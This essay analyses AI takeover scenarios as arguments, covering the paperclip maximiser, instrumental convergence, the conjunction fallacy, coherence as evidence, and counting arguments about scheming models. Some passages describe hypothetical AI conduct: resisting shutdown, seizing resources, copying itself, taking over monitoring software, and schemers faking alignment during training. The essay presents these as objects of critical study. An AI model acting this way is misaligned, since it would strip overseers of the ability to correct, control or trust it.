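A reader looking for reasons why a scenario might be wrong first has to know what it claims, and a story rarely makes that clear. It helps to rewrite the story as an argument, which takes five steps:

1. State the conclusion in one sentence, including whether it is about what could happen, what probably will, or what certainly will.
2. List the premises, including any that the author left out because they seemed obvious.
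3. Mark each premise as a definition, a fact, a forecast or a value.
4. Check that the conclusion follows, by trying to imagine a world where every premise is true and the conclusion is false.
5. Strike out every detail that the conclusion can do without.

Readers can use the marks to decide what kind of support to ask for. They can look up a fact, but they can only estimate how likely a forecast is to come true. Evidence alone won't settle a dispute about values. A definition is a choice, and the author mainly needs to use it consistently.

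The second step is usually the hardest. *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) used language models to extract arguments about AI from 463 transcripts of Lex Fridman's long podcast interviews. About 96% of the arguments had at least one unstated premise. Speakers stated nearly all of their factual claims, but only about half of their claims about causes and fewer than a tenth of their moral claims. These figures are rough, because the language models filled the gaps by assuming that each speaker was coherent. Leaving out the moral premises is mostly harmless, since most people already agree that extinction is bad. An argument is more likely to go wrong in an unstated claim about causes.

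AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, gives the takeover scenario in three steps. First, people create AI systems that have goals and outperform humans at many valuable tasks, including strategy. Second, this advantage lets the systems take control of the future. Third, the systems don't want the same things as humans, so the future they bring about is bad for us. All three steps are forecasts, and in the third, a difference in goals alone doesn't make the outcome bad. Neighbours often want different things without ruining each other's lives, and we can easily imagine AI systems being in charge, wanting something slightly different from what we want, and leaving us fairly well off. The argument also needs the premise that the systems' goals would differ from ours enough for their success to be a disaster.

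### Norton and Brown on thought experiments

Rewriting a thought experiment as an argument assumes that nothing important gets lost. The philosopher of science John Norton defends this assumption in *Are Thought Experiments Just What You Thought?* (1996). He holds that thought experiments are disguised arguments, which suppose something that may not be true and add colourful details that the conclusion doesn't need. On his view, they justify a belief only as far as the underlying argument does.

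Galileo's falling stones show how a numbered list can expose a premise that is easy to miss in a story. The contradiction refutes the claim that heavier stones fall faster, but Galileo wanted the stronger conclusion that all bodies fall at the same speed. That conclusion also requires the premise that nothing except weight could affect how fast a body falls, which is false in air, where a coin falls faster than a feather.

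James Robert Brown uses the same example to argue for the opposite view. In *The Laboratory of the Mind* (1991), he claims that a few thought experiments let people grasp a law of nature directly, much as some philosophers think mathematicians perceive facts about numbers. Brown points out that Galileo had no new data and did more than work out what followed from existing beliefs, yet he learned something about how bodies fall.

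If Norton is right, readers should check a thought experiment like any other argument, and should give no credence to one that nobody can turn into a good argument. If Brown is right, a failed reconstruction doesn't prove a thought experiment worthless, because its author may have seen something that the reconstruction missed. But Brown accepts that this kind of seeing can go wrong, and it's unclear how anyone would tell a real case from the misleading "aha" that people felt after solving an anagram. Norton adds that sometimes two opposing thought experiments both seem convincing, so people need some way to choose between them.

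Norton's method suits AI scenarios even if Brown is right about Galileo. Brown's best examples are about laws of nature, but what a company will build in ten years depends on budgets, rivals and accidents, which nobody can perceive with the mind's eye.

### The paperclip maximiser in full

Bostrom introduced the paperclip maximiser in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He wrote that it "seems perfectly possible" for a superintelligence to have a completely arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as it can, and to resist any attempt to change that goal. He also suggested that well-meaning programmers might build such a machine by mistake.

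People use this case to support two very different conclusions. One is a reply to anyone who thinks that an intelligent machine would surely have decent goals:

1. A machine is intelligent to the extent that it is good at finding ways to reach its goals, whatever they are. (Definition)
2. A machine could be extremely intelligent and have no goal except making paperclips. (Fact, about what is possible)
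3. Killing everyone to make paperclips is not decent. (Value)

Therefore, intelligence does not guarantee decent goals.

The conclusion follows because one counterexample disproves a universal claim, however rare it is. One coherent case of an intelligent machine with terrible goals disproves the guarantee that intelligent machines will have good goals, just as one triangle with unequal sides disproves the claim that all triangles have equal sides.

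The second premise needs support because a description can sound coherent but hide a contradiction, as "the largest prime number" does. The best support comes from programs that search for good moves. A chess engine looks through possible positions and chooses the move that leads to the best score. If a programmer reverses the scoring, the same engine searches just as thoroughly for the quickest way to lose. Bostrom later called the general idea the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal.

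None of this makes a paperclip maximiser likely. If "surely" means "almost certainly", a single imagined exception doesn't refute the claim. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, seems to hold a view like this. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes her as saying that extinction by AI is very unlikely and that she doesn't believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about our values. Neither the paperclip maximiser nor a count of how many possible goals are bad answers her view. But her view also needs support, such as evidence about the goals that training produces.

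The other conclusion people draw is that AI could well kill everyone. That takes a longer argument:

| Premise | Kind |
|---|---|
| 1. Someone builds a machine far better than people at planning, persuasion and engineering. | Forecast |
| 2. Its only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. | Forecast |
| 3. More resources would help it make more paperclips, and so would staying switched on. | Fact |
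| 4. It therefore takes all the resources it can and resists anyone who tries to switch it off. | Forecast |
| 5. People fail to stop it. | Forecast |
| 6. Nobody can survive on a planet of paperclip factories. | Fact |
| 7. Everyone's death would be terrible. | Value |

The third premise is an example of instrumental convergence, which Pinker did not address in his remark about alpha males. Swoboda and colleagues write that resources and staying switched on are useful for almost any goal, and so are thinking better and preventing people from changing the goal.

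The step from the third premise to the fourth needs more support than it seems to, because a reason to do something may be weak. Suppose a machine's only goal is to finish a crossword by noon. It has some reason to protect its power supply until then, but hardly any reason to seize a power station, because doing so is much harder than finishing the crossword and might get the machine switched off. The reason to seize resources is much stronger when a goal has no upper limit and when taking them is easy and safe.

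Changing a scenario's details shows which ones the argument needs. If the machine makes staples instead of paperclips, the argument is just as good. But changing "as many as possible" to "a thousand" removes most of the machine's reason to take over the planet. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that a machine with a limited goal might still use endless resources, because it could never be certain that it had reached the goal and would keep checking. This holds only if the machine would use any amount of resources to become slightly more certain, which is another premise.

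In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022), Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that the case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. If the word only means skill at reaching goals, it is easy to combine intelligence with any goal. But people who expect machines to overtake humans in general intelligence seem to mean something broader, and human intelligence includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth having. A machine with that ability might reconsider a goal such as making paperclips.

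A defender of the scenario can reply that understanding an ethical argument is different from caring about it. A con man, for example, may understand honesty very well. This reply shows that an intelligent paperclip maximiser is possible, but not how often a machine that could reconsider its goals would do so.

### Intelligence and power

In *How would AI kill all humans?* (The Conversation, September 2026, reprinted by CNA), the AI researcher Toby Walsh objects that the paperclip scenario "confuses intelligence with power". He argues that turning the planet into paperclip factories would require planning permission, and that interest groups would go to court and environmental activists would block the bulldozers. He compares the factories to today's data centres, which more and more people oppose.

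Walsh objects to the fifth premise, that people fail to stop the machine. This doesn't affect the shorter argument, because a powerless machine with terrible goals would still show that intelligence doesn't guarantee decency. But it is a fair objection to the disaster scenario, because Bostrom's 2003 story simply assumes that the machine wins.

Swoboda and colleagues answer a closely related objection, that people could just turn a dangerous AI off. They reply that a superintelligence would by definition far exceed humans at planning and persuasion. They think it could make money on financial markets, sway public opinion with fake content, and break into networks through undiscovered software flaws. It could also copy itself to other computers before anyone tried to shut it down. Such a system would not have to seek planning permission, and courts and protests work best against an opponent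 who acts openly and whom the authorities can punish.

This is a good reply to the details of Walsh's objection, but much of the machine's power comes from how "superintelligence" is defined. If the word means a system that beats people at everything, including getting its way, the fifth premise is almost true by definition. The first premise then becomes much harder to believe, because someone has to build a system that good. Defenders of the scenario have to use the same definition when they predict that the machine will exist and when they predict that it will win.

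*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) avoids this problem by stating its premises in terms of power. The first premise is that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and the second is that if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive has to reject one of these, and the paper identifies four ways to do so. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming that powerful, or people might ban the research. If AI does become that powerful, the systems' goals might keep them from destroying us, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Walsh's view suggests a further possibility, that machines become extremely intelligent but friction in the world keeps them from becoming extremely powerful.

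Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, tested the power premise on its own. As one of them explained in Scientific American in May 2025, they hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. A single well-described case could refute that hypothesis. The researchers did not establish such a case in their report, but they couldn't rule one out either. Even a successful case would only have shown that an AI could kill everyone if it tried.

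### How an "if" gets lost

In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticised ethicists who wrote about nanotechnology and human enhancement. They would start with a hypothetical technology and move to a consequence that seemed to demand immediate attention. He complained that a merely possible future looked inevitable by the end of the sentence. In one of his examples, if people could stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. This is reasonable, but it easily turns into an accusation against anyone who doubts that the research will succeed.

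The mistake is to go from "if P, then Q" to Q without establishing P, which is easy to do when writing about AI. Most people would agree that if someone built an extremely powerful machine that cared only about paperclips, the result would be terrible. A few pages later, an author may describe how the machine *will* hide its plans, having dropped the first two premises in the table. Readers can catch this by looking for where "if" and "would" become "when" and "will". They can then put back any missing premise and mark it as a forecast.

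Nordmann also complained that ethical concern is scarce and that people shouldn't waste it on incredible futures when real developments need it. Rebecca Roache replied in *Ethics, Speculation, and Values* (2008) that refusing to discuss speculative cases would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important projects in ethics. In her view, people should direct their concern to whatever is most valuable, which may not be the most current issue or the one most likely to arise.

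Roache has a good answer to the complaint about attention, but it doesn't excuse the mistake in logic. If anything, her view makes that mistake more serious, because anyone comparing a remote future danger with a present harm has to remember how remote the danger is.

### Writing out the dismissals

Nordmann's complaint about attention has a modern version, which Swoboda and colleagues call the Distraction Argument. It is one of three popular arguments against worrying about extinction that they reconstruct from articles and interviews. They aim for a plausible version of each argument and don't attribute every premise to a particular critic, so a fault in a reconstruction may not be a fault in what any critic said.

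The Distraction Argument starts with four supposed effects of talk about extinction: it increases hype and investment, gives technology executives more influence, leads companies to steer discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for the future. The conclusion is that this talk distracts people from the harm AI does now. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would take attention away from present harms. For instance, funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than fear of extinction does. They accept that there may be some distraction but find little evidence that there is much. Most of their evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, so this may have changed since.

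The Distraction Argument is a poor reason to dismiss a scenario, because its conclusion is about how people spend their attention. Even if all its premises are true, they don't make an AI takeover any less likely.

The first premise of the Argument from Human Frailty is that AI can threaten humanity's existence only through human failings such as recklessness, malice or poor foresight. The second is that we already have other reasons to reduce these failings. The conclusion is that there is little need to spend much on studying takeover scenarios. We can test the first premise by looking for a danger that involves no human failing. Swoboda and colleagues suggest a case in which unconnected researchers each do something harmless, but their results are dangerous in combination. A defender can reply that failing to foresee the combination is also a human frailty. But if every bad outcome counts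 as frailty, the premise is true by definition and doesn't help us decide which failings to fix. Finding that out may well require studying takeover scenarios.

According to the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, a superintelligence could threaten us only after people had missed several chances to stop it. They would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, let it have weapons, and fail to switch it off. Pinker gives the shortest version, saying that the way to deal with a "Doomsday Computer" is not to build one.

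This argument supports the conclusion that people could prevent the disaster. To reassure us that they will, it needs two more premises: people will recognise a checkpoint when they reach it, and enough of them will agree to stop. Swoboda and colleagues doubt both. New abilities have appeared in AI models without much warning, and no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023. That refusal is fairly weak evidence about what laboratories would do after a frightening accident, but a sceptic who relies on checkpoints still has to give some reason to expect agreement.

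Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, makes a fuller case against doom, which Truong and colleagues reconstruct in 12 premises from an interview he gave. LeCun expects human-level AI to arrive gradually, leaving time for safety measures. He thinks that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate and that designers can control how AI behaves. He also compares AI to jet engines, which engineers made safe through decades of small improvements.

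The language models added unstated premises to connect these claims to his conclusion, and two of them are weak. The first is that doom scenarios assume intelligence leads to domination. The paperclip argument doesn't need this assumption, because its machine takes over to make paperclips. The second is that a scenario is implausible if it has false assumptions. But people can argue badly for a true conclusion, and a scenario may not depend on the assumption that is false. LeCun might reject both premises, but he would then need other premises to replace them.

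The comparison with jet engines also assumes that humanity would survive each failure. Engineers could learn from plane crashes because the crashes left most people unharmed. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist whose interview the researchers compare with LeCun's, thinks that a single failure with superintelligence could be fatal for humanity. If he is right, AI developers can't rely on decades of small improvements as jet engineers did.

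The language models traced the disagreement to a different pair of premises. LeCun's is that design can control how AI behaves, and Yampolskiy's is that controlling superintelligence is fundamentally impossible. The models labeled both as facts, which seems wrong because both are at least partly about machines that don't exist yet. Yampolskiy's premise is also almost the same as his conclusion, that nobody can adequately control the risks of superintelligent AI, so anyone who doubts the conclusion will doubt the premise too.

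Truong and colleagues repeated this comparison for 1,072 pairs of opposing arguments about extinction. The two sides first disagreed over a causal claim in about 37% of pairs, a forecast in 27%, a fact in 19%, a definition in 17% and values in only about 1%. The pairs came from just 69 conclusions, so a few guests who talked a lot may account for many of them, but the result fits the examples here, since LeCun and Yampolskiy both want humanity to survive.

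In his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued that AI doesn't want to kill you "because it's not alive". The unstated premise is that only living things can have goals. If a goal is a felt desire, this may be true, but the paperclip scenario doesn't need a machine that feels anything. If having a goal means reliably steering towards some outcome, a chess engine is a counterexample, because it steers towards checkmate without being alive. Andreessen could still be right that AI won't kill us, but he would need a different reason.

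## Why a coherent scenario can still be improbable

Listing a scenario's premises makes it easy to see how many things must be true for it to happen. Each premise may be reasonable and consistent with the others, but the scenario happens as described only if all of them are true.

A claim that several things are all true is a conjunction. By the conjunction rule, a conjunction is never more probable than any of its parts:

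$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(A)$$

Every day with both rain and a late bus is a day with rain, so days with both can't outnumber rainy days. The same is true of any two events, whether or not one causes the other.

Each detail added to a scenario is one more thing that must come true for the whole scenario to come true. If a scenario has twelve details, and each has a 90% chance of coming true given that all the earlier ones do, the chance that the whole scenario comes true is 0.9¹², or about 28%. A reader can therefore be right to find each detail likely, given the ones before it, even though the scenario is probably wrong somewhere.

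Details make a scenario easier to believe. "An AI company loses control of one of its models" leaves a reader wondering how. "An engineer, rushing to beat a rival's launch, gives a model the passwords to the company's servers, and the company loses control of it" explains how, with a familiar motive. But the second statement is less probable, because it describes only one of the ways the first could come true.

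### Linda and the forecasters

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) showed that people often judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone, a mistake called the conjunction fallacy. They described a woman named Linda, who was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, had studied philosophy, and as a student had cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it.

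Linda's description fits a feminist much better than it fits a bank teller, so adding feminism makes the statement sound more like her. Scenarios more often persuade by linking causes to effects, which produces the same mistake. In another problem, 58% of students thought a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack at all. When the age and the heart attack belonged to two unrelated men, only 29% made the mistake. Each fact was as probable as before, but the age no longer helped explain the heart attack.

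Professional forecasters also gave a higher probability to a detailed scenario than to one of its parts. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional forecasters. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, over three times as high.

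The researchers suggest this happens because people find it natural to ask how probable an effect is given its cause. If Soviet troops had invaded Poland, a diplomatic break would have been fairly likely. That conditional probability seems to raise people's estimate for the whole story, even though the invasion would also have to happen.

Each forecaster saw only one version, though, so nobody contradicted themselves. The mention of Poland may have reminded the second group of a real danger that the first group had forgotten, in which case the first group's estimate was too low. We can't tell from the experiment which estimate was closer to the truth, but it does show that people judging the probability of a bare outcome can overlook routes to it that would seem obvious once mentioned.

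In his LessWrong essay *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky applies the result to futurists and asks readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to a prediction. The question also applies to his own story about Sable, as he and Soares accept.

### What people mean by "probable"

Perhaps the students weren't making a mistake about probability. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, argued that "probable" has many everyday meanings, including "plausible" and "credible", and that people pick the one that makes sense of the conversation. If the question were about mathematical probability, the description of Linda would be pointless, since the answer would be the same without it. So people assume the experimenter wants to know which statement fits her better.

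To test this, they asked 18 students in Munich to solve the problem and then explain "probability" to an imaginary person who didn't know the word. Fifteen of the 18 committed the supposed fallacy. Of the 39 explanations they offered, only 7 were mathematical, and the most common was "possibility". In a second study, the researchers first asked how typical a bank teller or feminist Linda was, which gave participants a use for the description. Mistakes on the probability question that followed fell from 88% to 59%. In a third, they told 20 students about 200 women like Linda and asked how many were bank tellers, how many were feminists and how many were both, and none of the students gave an impossible answer.

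Kahneman replied that asking the same person about both groups of women reveals what is being tested. He and Hertwig ran experiments together to settle the disagreement, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) avoided the word "probable" and asked how many of 100 people like Linda fitted a description, with different people judging different descriptions. Hertwig suspected that some people read "bank tellers and feminists" as everyone in either group, just as "friends and colleagues" can mean all of someone's friends plus all of their colleagues. He proposed a clearer phrase, "bank tellers and are feminists", and expected it to remove the effect, while Kahneman expected the effect to remain.

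Twenty years later, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the test with 1,032 people and a plan they had registered in advance. The average estimates, out of 100, were:

| | Bank tellers | "and" | "and are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mellers and colleagues, one other group to judge | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
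| Mellers and colleagues, no other groups | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Mellers and colleagues, five other groups | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues, no other groups | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |

Hertwig's phrase worked in one of the three original experiments, in which people judged a single description with nothing to compare it to. Both men had results to explain, and Hertwig accepted that the ambiguity of "and" was only one cause. The larger replication used the same set-up as that experiment and found the effect again. But neither phrase had any effect in the replication's second story, about a bohemian named James who might be a Republican and an artist.

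Bets also avoid problems with wording. Tversky and Kahneman offered students $25 if a sequence they chose turned up in repeated rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. The choices included red-green-red-red-red and the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The longer sequence can't appear without the shorter one, but 65% of those playing for real money chose it, presumably because the extra green made it seem more typical of the die. Bonini, Tentori and Osherson (2004), in *A Different Conjunction Fallacy*, designed bets to prevent people from misreading the options and still found frequent mistakes.

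The wording of the Linda problem explains some of the errors people make on it, but not all of them. A student who takes "probable" to mean "a credible story", as Hertwig and Gigerenzer suggest, may have understood the experimenter perfectly well. But a reader who finds an AI scenario credible in that sense, and changes career as if it had a high probability, has made a consequential mistake.

Thinking in counts rather than percentages makes people less likely to judge a specific event more probable than a general one that includes it. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey fit each description, 65% of people gave a higher figure for men over 55 who had had heart attacks than for all men who had had heart attacks. When they asked how many out of 100 men fit each description, only 25% did. A reader can apply this to a scenario by imagining 100 futures that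 fit what we know now, then estimating how many include the outcome at all and how many reach it in the way the scenario describes.

### Imagining an outcome makes it seem likelier

A detailed story also gets readers to picture its ending, which affects how likely they think that ending is, even if they never compare the story with a shorter version. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports an experiment with 97 students before the 1976 American presidential election. Those who imagined Jimmy Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than those who imagined Gerald Ford winning did. Carroll attributed this to people judging how likely something is partly by how easily it comes to mind.

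The effect appeared for both candidates, so at least one group was moving away from the truth. If imagining Carter's victory had led people to notice real evidence for it, imagining Ford's should not have shifted expectations the other way.

Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) found that people who imagined winning a contest or being arrested came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. Derek Koehler reviewed this research in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) and concluded that any task that makes people temporarily treat a claim as true tends to raise their confidence in it. They frame the question around the claim, read ambiguous evidence in its favour, and look for more evidence that supports it. Readers of a fifty-page scenario have to treat its claims as true throughout, which may make them more confident in it.

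The effect doesn't depend on wanting the outcome, and it doesn't always make people more alarmed. In *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* (2004), mock jurors read about a murder suspect whose DNA matched a sample from the crime. They took the suspect's claim that the match was a coincidence more seriously when they could easily imagine other people who would also match. Someone who can easily picture the next ten years being much like the last ten, but can't picture an AI takeover, may underestimate the chance of a takeover for the same reason.

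When a takeover scenario raises a reader's estimate of takeover, some of the increase may be justified, because working out how something could happen can reveal a route they had wrongly ruled out. Considering the opposite outcome can help test whether this has happened. If a story about AI systems staying under control raises the reader's estimate of that outcome just as much, both increases probably come more from the effect of imagining a story than from anything the reader learned about AI.

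### Whether fitting together is evidence of truth

Philosophers have tried to prove that we have some reason to believe an account when its parts support one another, and have mostly found that this isn't so. Their finding matters here because a defender of a scenario could accept everything said about Linda and still think that coherence counts for something.

In *What Price Coherence?* (1994), Peter Klein and Ted Warfield described a detective investigating a man named Dunnit. The detective believes that Dunnit had a motive and committed the murder, but also that credible witnesses report seeing him 200 miles away at the time. These beliefs fit together badly until the detective comes to believe that Dunnit has an identical twin, whom the witnesses saw. But the new set contains all the old beliefs plus another, so by the conjunction rule it can't be more probable than the old set. To use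 invented numbers, if the old set had a 10% chance of being entirely true, and the added belief had a 70% chance of being true given the old set, the more coherent set would have only a 7% chance.

An author may fill a gap in a scenario by adding a detail. Suppose readers object that someone would notice an AI system copying itself to other computers, and the author adds that the system has taken over the monitoring software. The story is now more coherent, but it also contains one more claim that could be false.

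One can fairly object that a longer account was bound to lose that comparison. But greater coherence doesn't always make an account more probable, even when both accounts start with the same chance of being true and are supported by equally reliable witnesses. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) that no way of ranking sets of claims by coherence always places the more probable set higher, other things being equal.

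A small invented case shows why. Two stories each make three claims, and each has a 10% chance of being entirely true. They differ in how they tend to go wrong:

- Story A has a 90% chance of being wrong in exactly two of its claims.
- Story B has a 20% chance of being wrong in exactly one claim and a 70% chance of being wrong in all three.

Three independent witnesses then confirm one claim each. If a witness is a tenth as likely to confirm a false claim as a true one, the probability that every claim is true rises to about 92% for Story A and 83% for Story B. If a witness is half as likely to confirm a false claim as a true one, the figures are 31% for Story A and 35% for Story B. Story B is now the more probable one, although the claims in each story fit together exactly as before. So we can't tell which story's coherence makes it more credible without knowing how reliable the witnesses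 are.

Erik Olsson proved a related result in *Against Coherence* (2005). He also explained why people are tempted to think that coherence makes an account more likely to be true. In ordinary life, we hear accounts from several people, and their agreement is often good evidence.

### When agreement does count

Agreement between sources makes a claim more probable if each source is evidence on its own and the sources are independent. Suppose three people report a claim that has a 1% probability, and each report is ten times more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. If they reached it separately, the likelihood ratios multiply to 1,000 and the probability rises to about 91%. If the second and third people are repeating the first, their reports add nothing, and the probability rises to only about 9%. If each report is just as probable whether the claim is true or false, the ratios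 are all 1, and the probability stays at 1% however many reports there are.

The parts of a scenario are usually not independent. One author or small team chose them to fit together and would have changed any that didn't, so their consistency is weaker evidence than agreement among separate sources. The evidence would be stronger if economists, computer security researchers and people who train models had each arrived at the same weak point without reading one another's work. Some of that may have happened with AI risk, but many people who write about it have read the same few books and each other's blogs, so it takes some work to find out how many separate sources there are.

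Scientists who study the distant past also tell stories, with good reason. Adrian Currie and Kim Sterelny (2017) argued in *In Defence of Story-Telling* that these scientists often have to propose speculative links between events they know fairly well. They can then use the story to decide what to look for. In 1980, Luis Alvarez and colleagues found unusual amounts of iridium in the layer of rock that marks the end of the dinosaurs, and suggested that a large asteroid had hit the Earth. The impact should have left an enormous crater, and other researchers identified one in Mexico about a decade later. Currie and Sterelny add that such stories become harder to invent as knowledge grows, because a new one has to fit everything known about how things worked in the period it describes.

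This argument supports using scenarios to guide research, but it gives less support to believing them. We know that the dinosaurs lived and that they died out, so the asteroid explanation has to connect two known facts. An AI takeover scenario starts from companies and models that exist, but its author has to make up the ending, so the evidence constrains the story much less.

### One route and many

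It is just as mistaken to conclude that an outcome is improbable because each story about it is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an outcome could come about in twenty ways, each with a 1% chance, and that no two can happen together. A story about any one of them has a 99% chance of being wrong, but the outcome has a 20% chance of happening because the separate chances add up.

The same is true of ordinary predictions. If someone predicts that a particular couple will divorce in March 2031 after an argument about a kitchen extension, a sensible person will not believe it, because the prediction is so specific. But showing that the couple won't argue about a kitchen extension does very little to show that they will stay married.

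Tversky and Kahneman warned that people who judge by scenarios will underestimate the probability of outcomes that can happen in many ways, each of them unlikely. A careful plan can fail in many such ways, so no single story of failure sounds convincing, while the story in which the plan works is easy to tell. They demonstrated the general problem by asking students about words. In 60 seconds, students could list an average of 6.4 seven-letter words ending in "ing", but only 2.9 seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter. Other students estimated how many words of each kind four pages of a novel would contain, and their median estimates were 13.4 and 4.7. Every word in the first group belongs to the second, but the second seemed smaller because its members were harder to bring to mind.

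Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore fairly predict extinction without predicting the Sable story, but a claim that there are many routes needs its own checks. If two of the twenty routes are the same one with different details, adding up their probabilities counts it twice. If all twenty need a common premise, their total probability can't be higher than that of the premise. Suppose someone thinks there is only a 5% chance that anyone will ever build a machine that could defeat humanity. They can't also accept twenty mutually exclusive routes at 1% each that all start with such a machine, because those add up to 20%, so either the 5% is too low or the estimates for the routes are too high.

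There are also many routes to a good outcome, but few people write them up. If an author lists twenty ways for things to go wrong and one way for them to go right, the lengths of the lists reflect the effort put into each, so comparing them doesn't give a probability. For that, the author has to estimate how much of the total probability belongs to good outcomes and how much to bad ones.

### Counting possible goals

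Some arguments for AI risk try to get a probability by comparing how many possible goals are of each kind. *Counting arguments in ai safety* gives the general form, which is that if we draw from a space with many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. A superintelligent AI could have any of a vast number of goals, and very few of them are compatible with our survival. So, according to the argument, we should expect the AI to have a goal that kills us unless we have good reason to think that training selects a compatible one.

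The paperclip maximiser shows only that a terrible goal is possible. An argument from the number of bad goals to their probability needs something like the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every case when we have no reason to favour any of them. The principle works for a die because its faces are alike in every way that affects how it lands, and long experience confirms it.

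In other cases, the principle of indifference gives different answers depending on how someone divides up the possibilities. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen used the example of a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres. If all lengths are equally likely, the chance that the next cube has a side of no more than 1 centimetre is 1/2. But the volumes run up to 8 cubic centimetres, and a cube with a side of 1 centimetre has a volume of 1. If all volumes are equally likely, the chance is 1/8.

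The same thing happens when we assign equal probabilities to an AI's possible goals. If we divide them into goals that people would survive and goals that they wouldn't, each kind gets 50%. If we then divide the second kind into 99 goals, such as making paperclips or staples, the probability of survival falls to 1%, even though neither the AI nor our knowledge of how its developers will train it has changed.

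*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) makes this criticism of an argument in Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023). Carlsmith examines whether training might produce a schemer, a model that pretends to share its developers' aims so that it can gain power later. The argument is that a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because almost any goal would give it a reason to behave well until it is safe to stop. Models that really share the developers' aims are a much narrower group, so there seem to be many more kinds of schemer.

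Belrose and Pope answered that the same reasoning leads to a false prediction about neural networks, the kind of program behind modern AI. Suppose a network learns to label photographs as cats or dogs and then gets ten new ones. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to label them, and only one is completely right. A large network could label the old photographs perfectly and the new ones in any of these 1,024 ways. Counting would therefore lead us to expect it to do no better on the new photographs than a coin toss. Fitting the training examples but doing badly on others is called overfitting. In practice, trained networks usually do far better than chance, so training must heavily favour some of the possibilities.

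Engineers' precautions explain only part of why neural networks avoid overfitting. It is therefore only partly right to object that overfitting was a real problem until engineers found ways to avoid it, and that nobody has yet done the same for scheming. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues (2017) found that large networks could memorise photographs with random labels. Given the correct labels, the same kinds of network still did well on new photographs after the researchers removed the usual safeguards against overfitting. Something in ordinary training favours solutions that also work on new cases.

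Doing well on new photographs doesn't show that a system has the right goal, though. Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an AI system to play a video game in which it had to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the system often ran past it to the right-hand end. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same score in training, and the system had learned to go right, which its designers didn't intend. This result supports the worry behind the counting argument, but not the counting itself. Countless strange goals would also have fitted the training, yet the system learned a simple rule that anyone looking at the levels could have guessed, rather than picking a goal at random.

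Carlsmith himself preferred a looser version of the argument, which he called hazy and which needs no exact count. It holds that there seem to be many ways for a model to be a schemer and still score well, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid all of them. Belrose and Pope think this version fails too, because equally hazy reasoning would have led people to expect overfitting. The hazy version seems to give a reason not to dismiss scheming, but no particular reason to put its probability at 5% or at 50%.

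A defender can also count settings of a network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A goal that a million settings would produce then gets more weight than a goal that only one setting would produce. This is an improvement because it takes into account how developers make these systems. But training starts from one setting and moves step by step towards higher scores, rather than picking settings at random, so it might still rarely reach a goal that many settings would produce.

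Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares counting arguments about AI to a common creationist argument. Creationists count the possible sequences of a protein, note that hardly any do anything useful, and conclude that such proteins could never have arisen by chance. Even if their arithmetic is right, the conclusion doesn't follow, because evolution keeps small changes that work and builds on them rather than picking whole sequences at random.

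This comparison works well for goals that would cause bad behaviour in training, because training removes them much as natural selection removes useless proteins. It works less well for schemers, which by definition behave well during training and so may score as highly as honest models. If they do, the result depends on which kind of model training reaches more easily. That might be honest models, since they can do a task without also working out why to pretend, or it might be schemers, since almost any long-term goal would give a model a reason to pretend.

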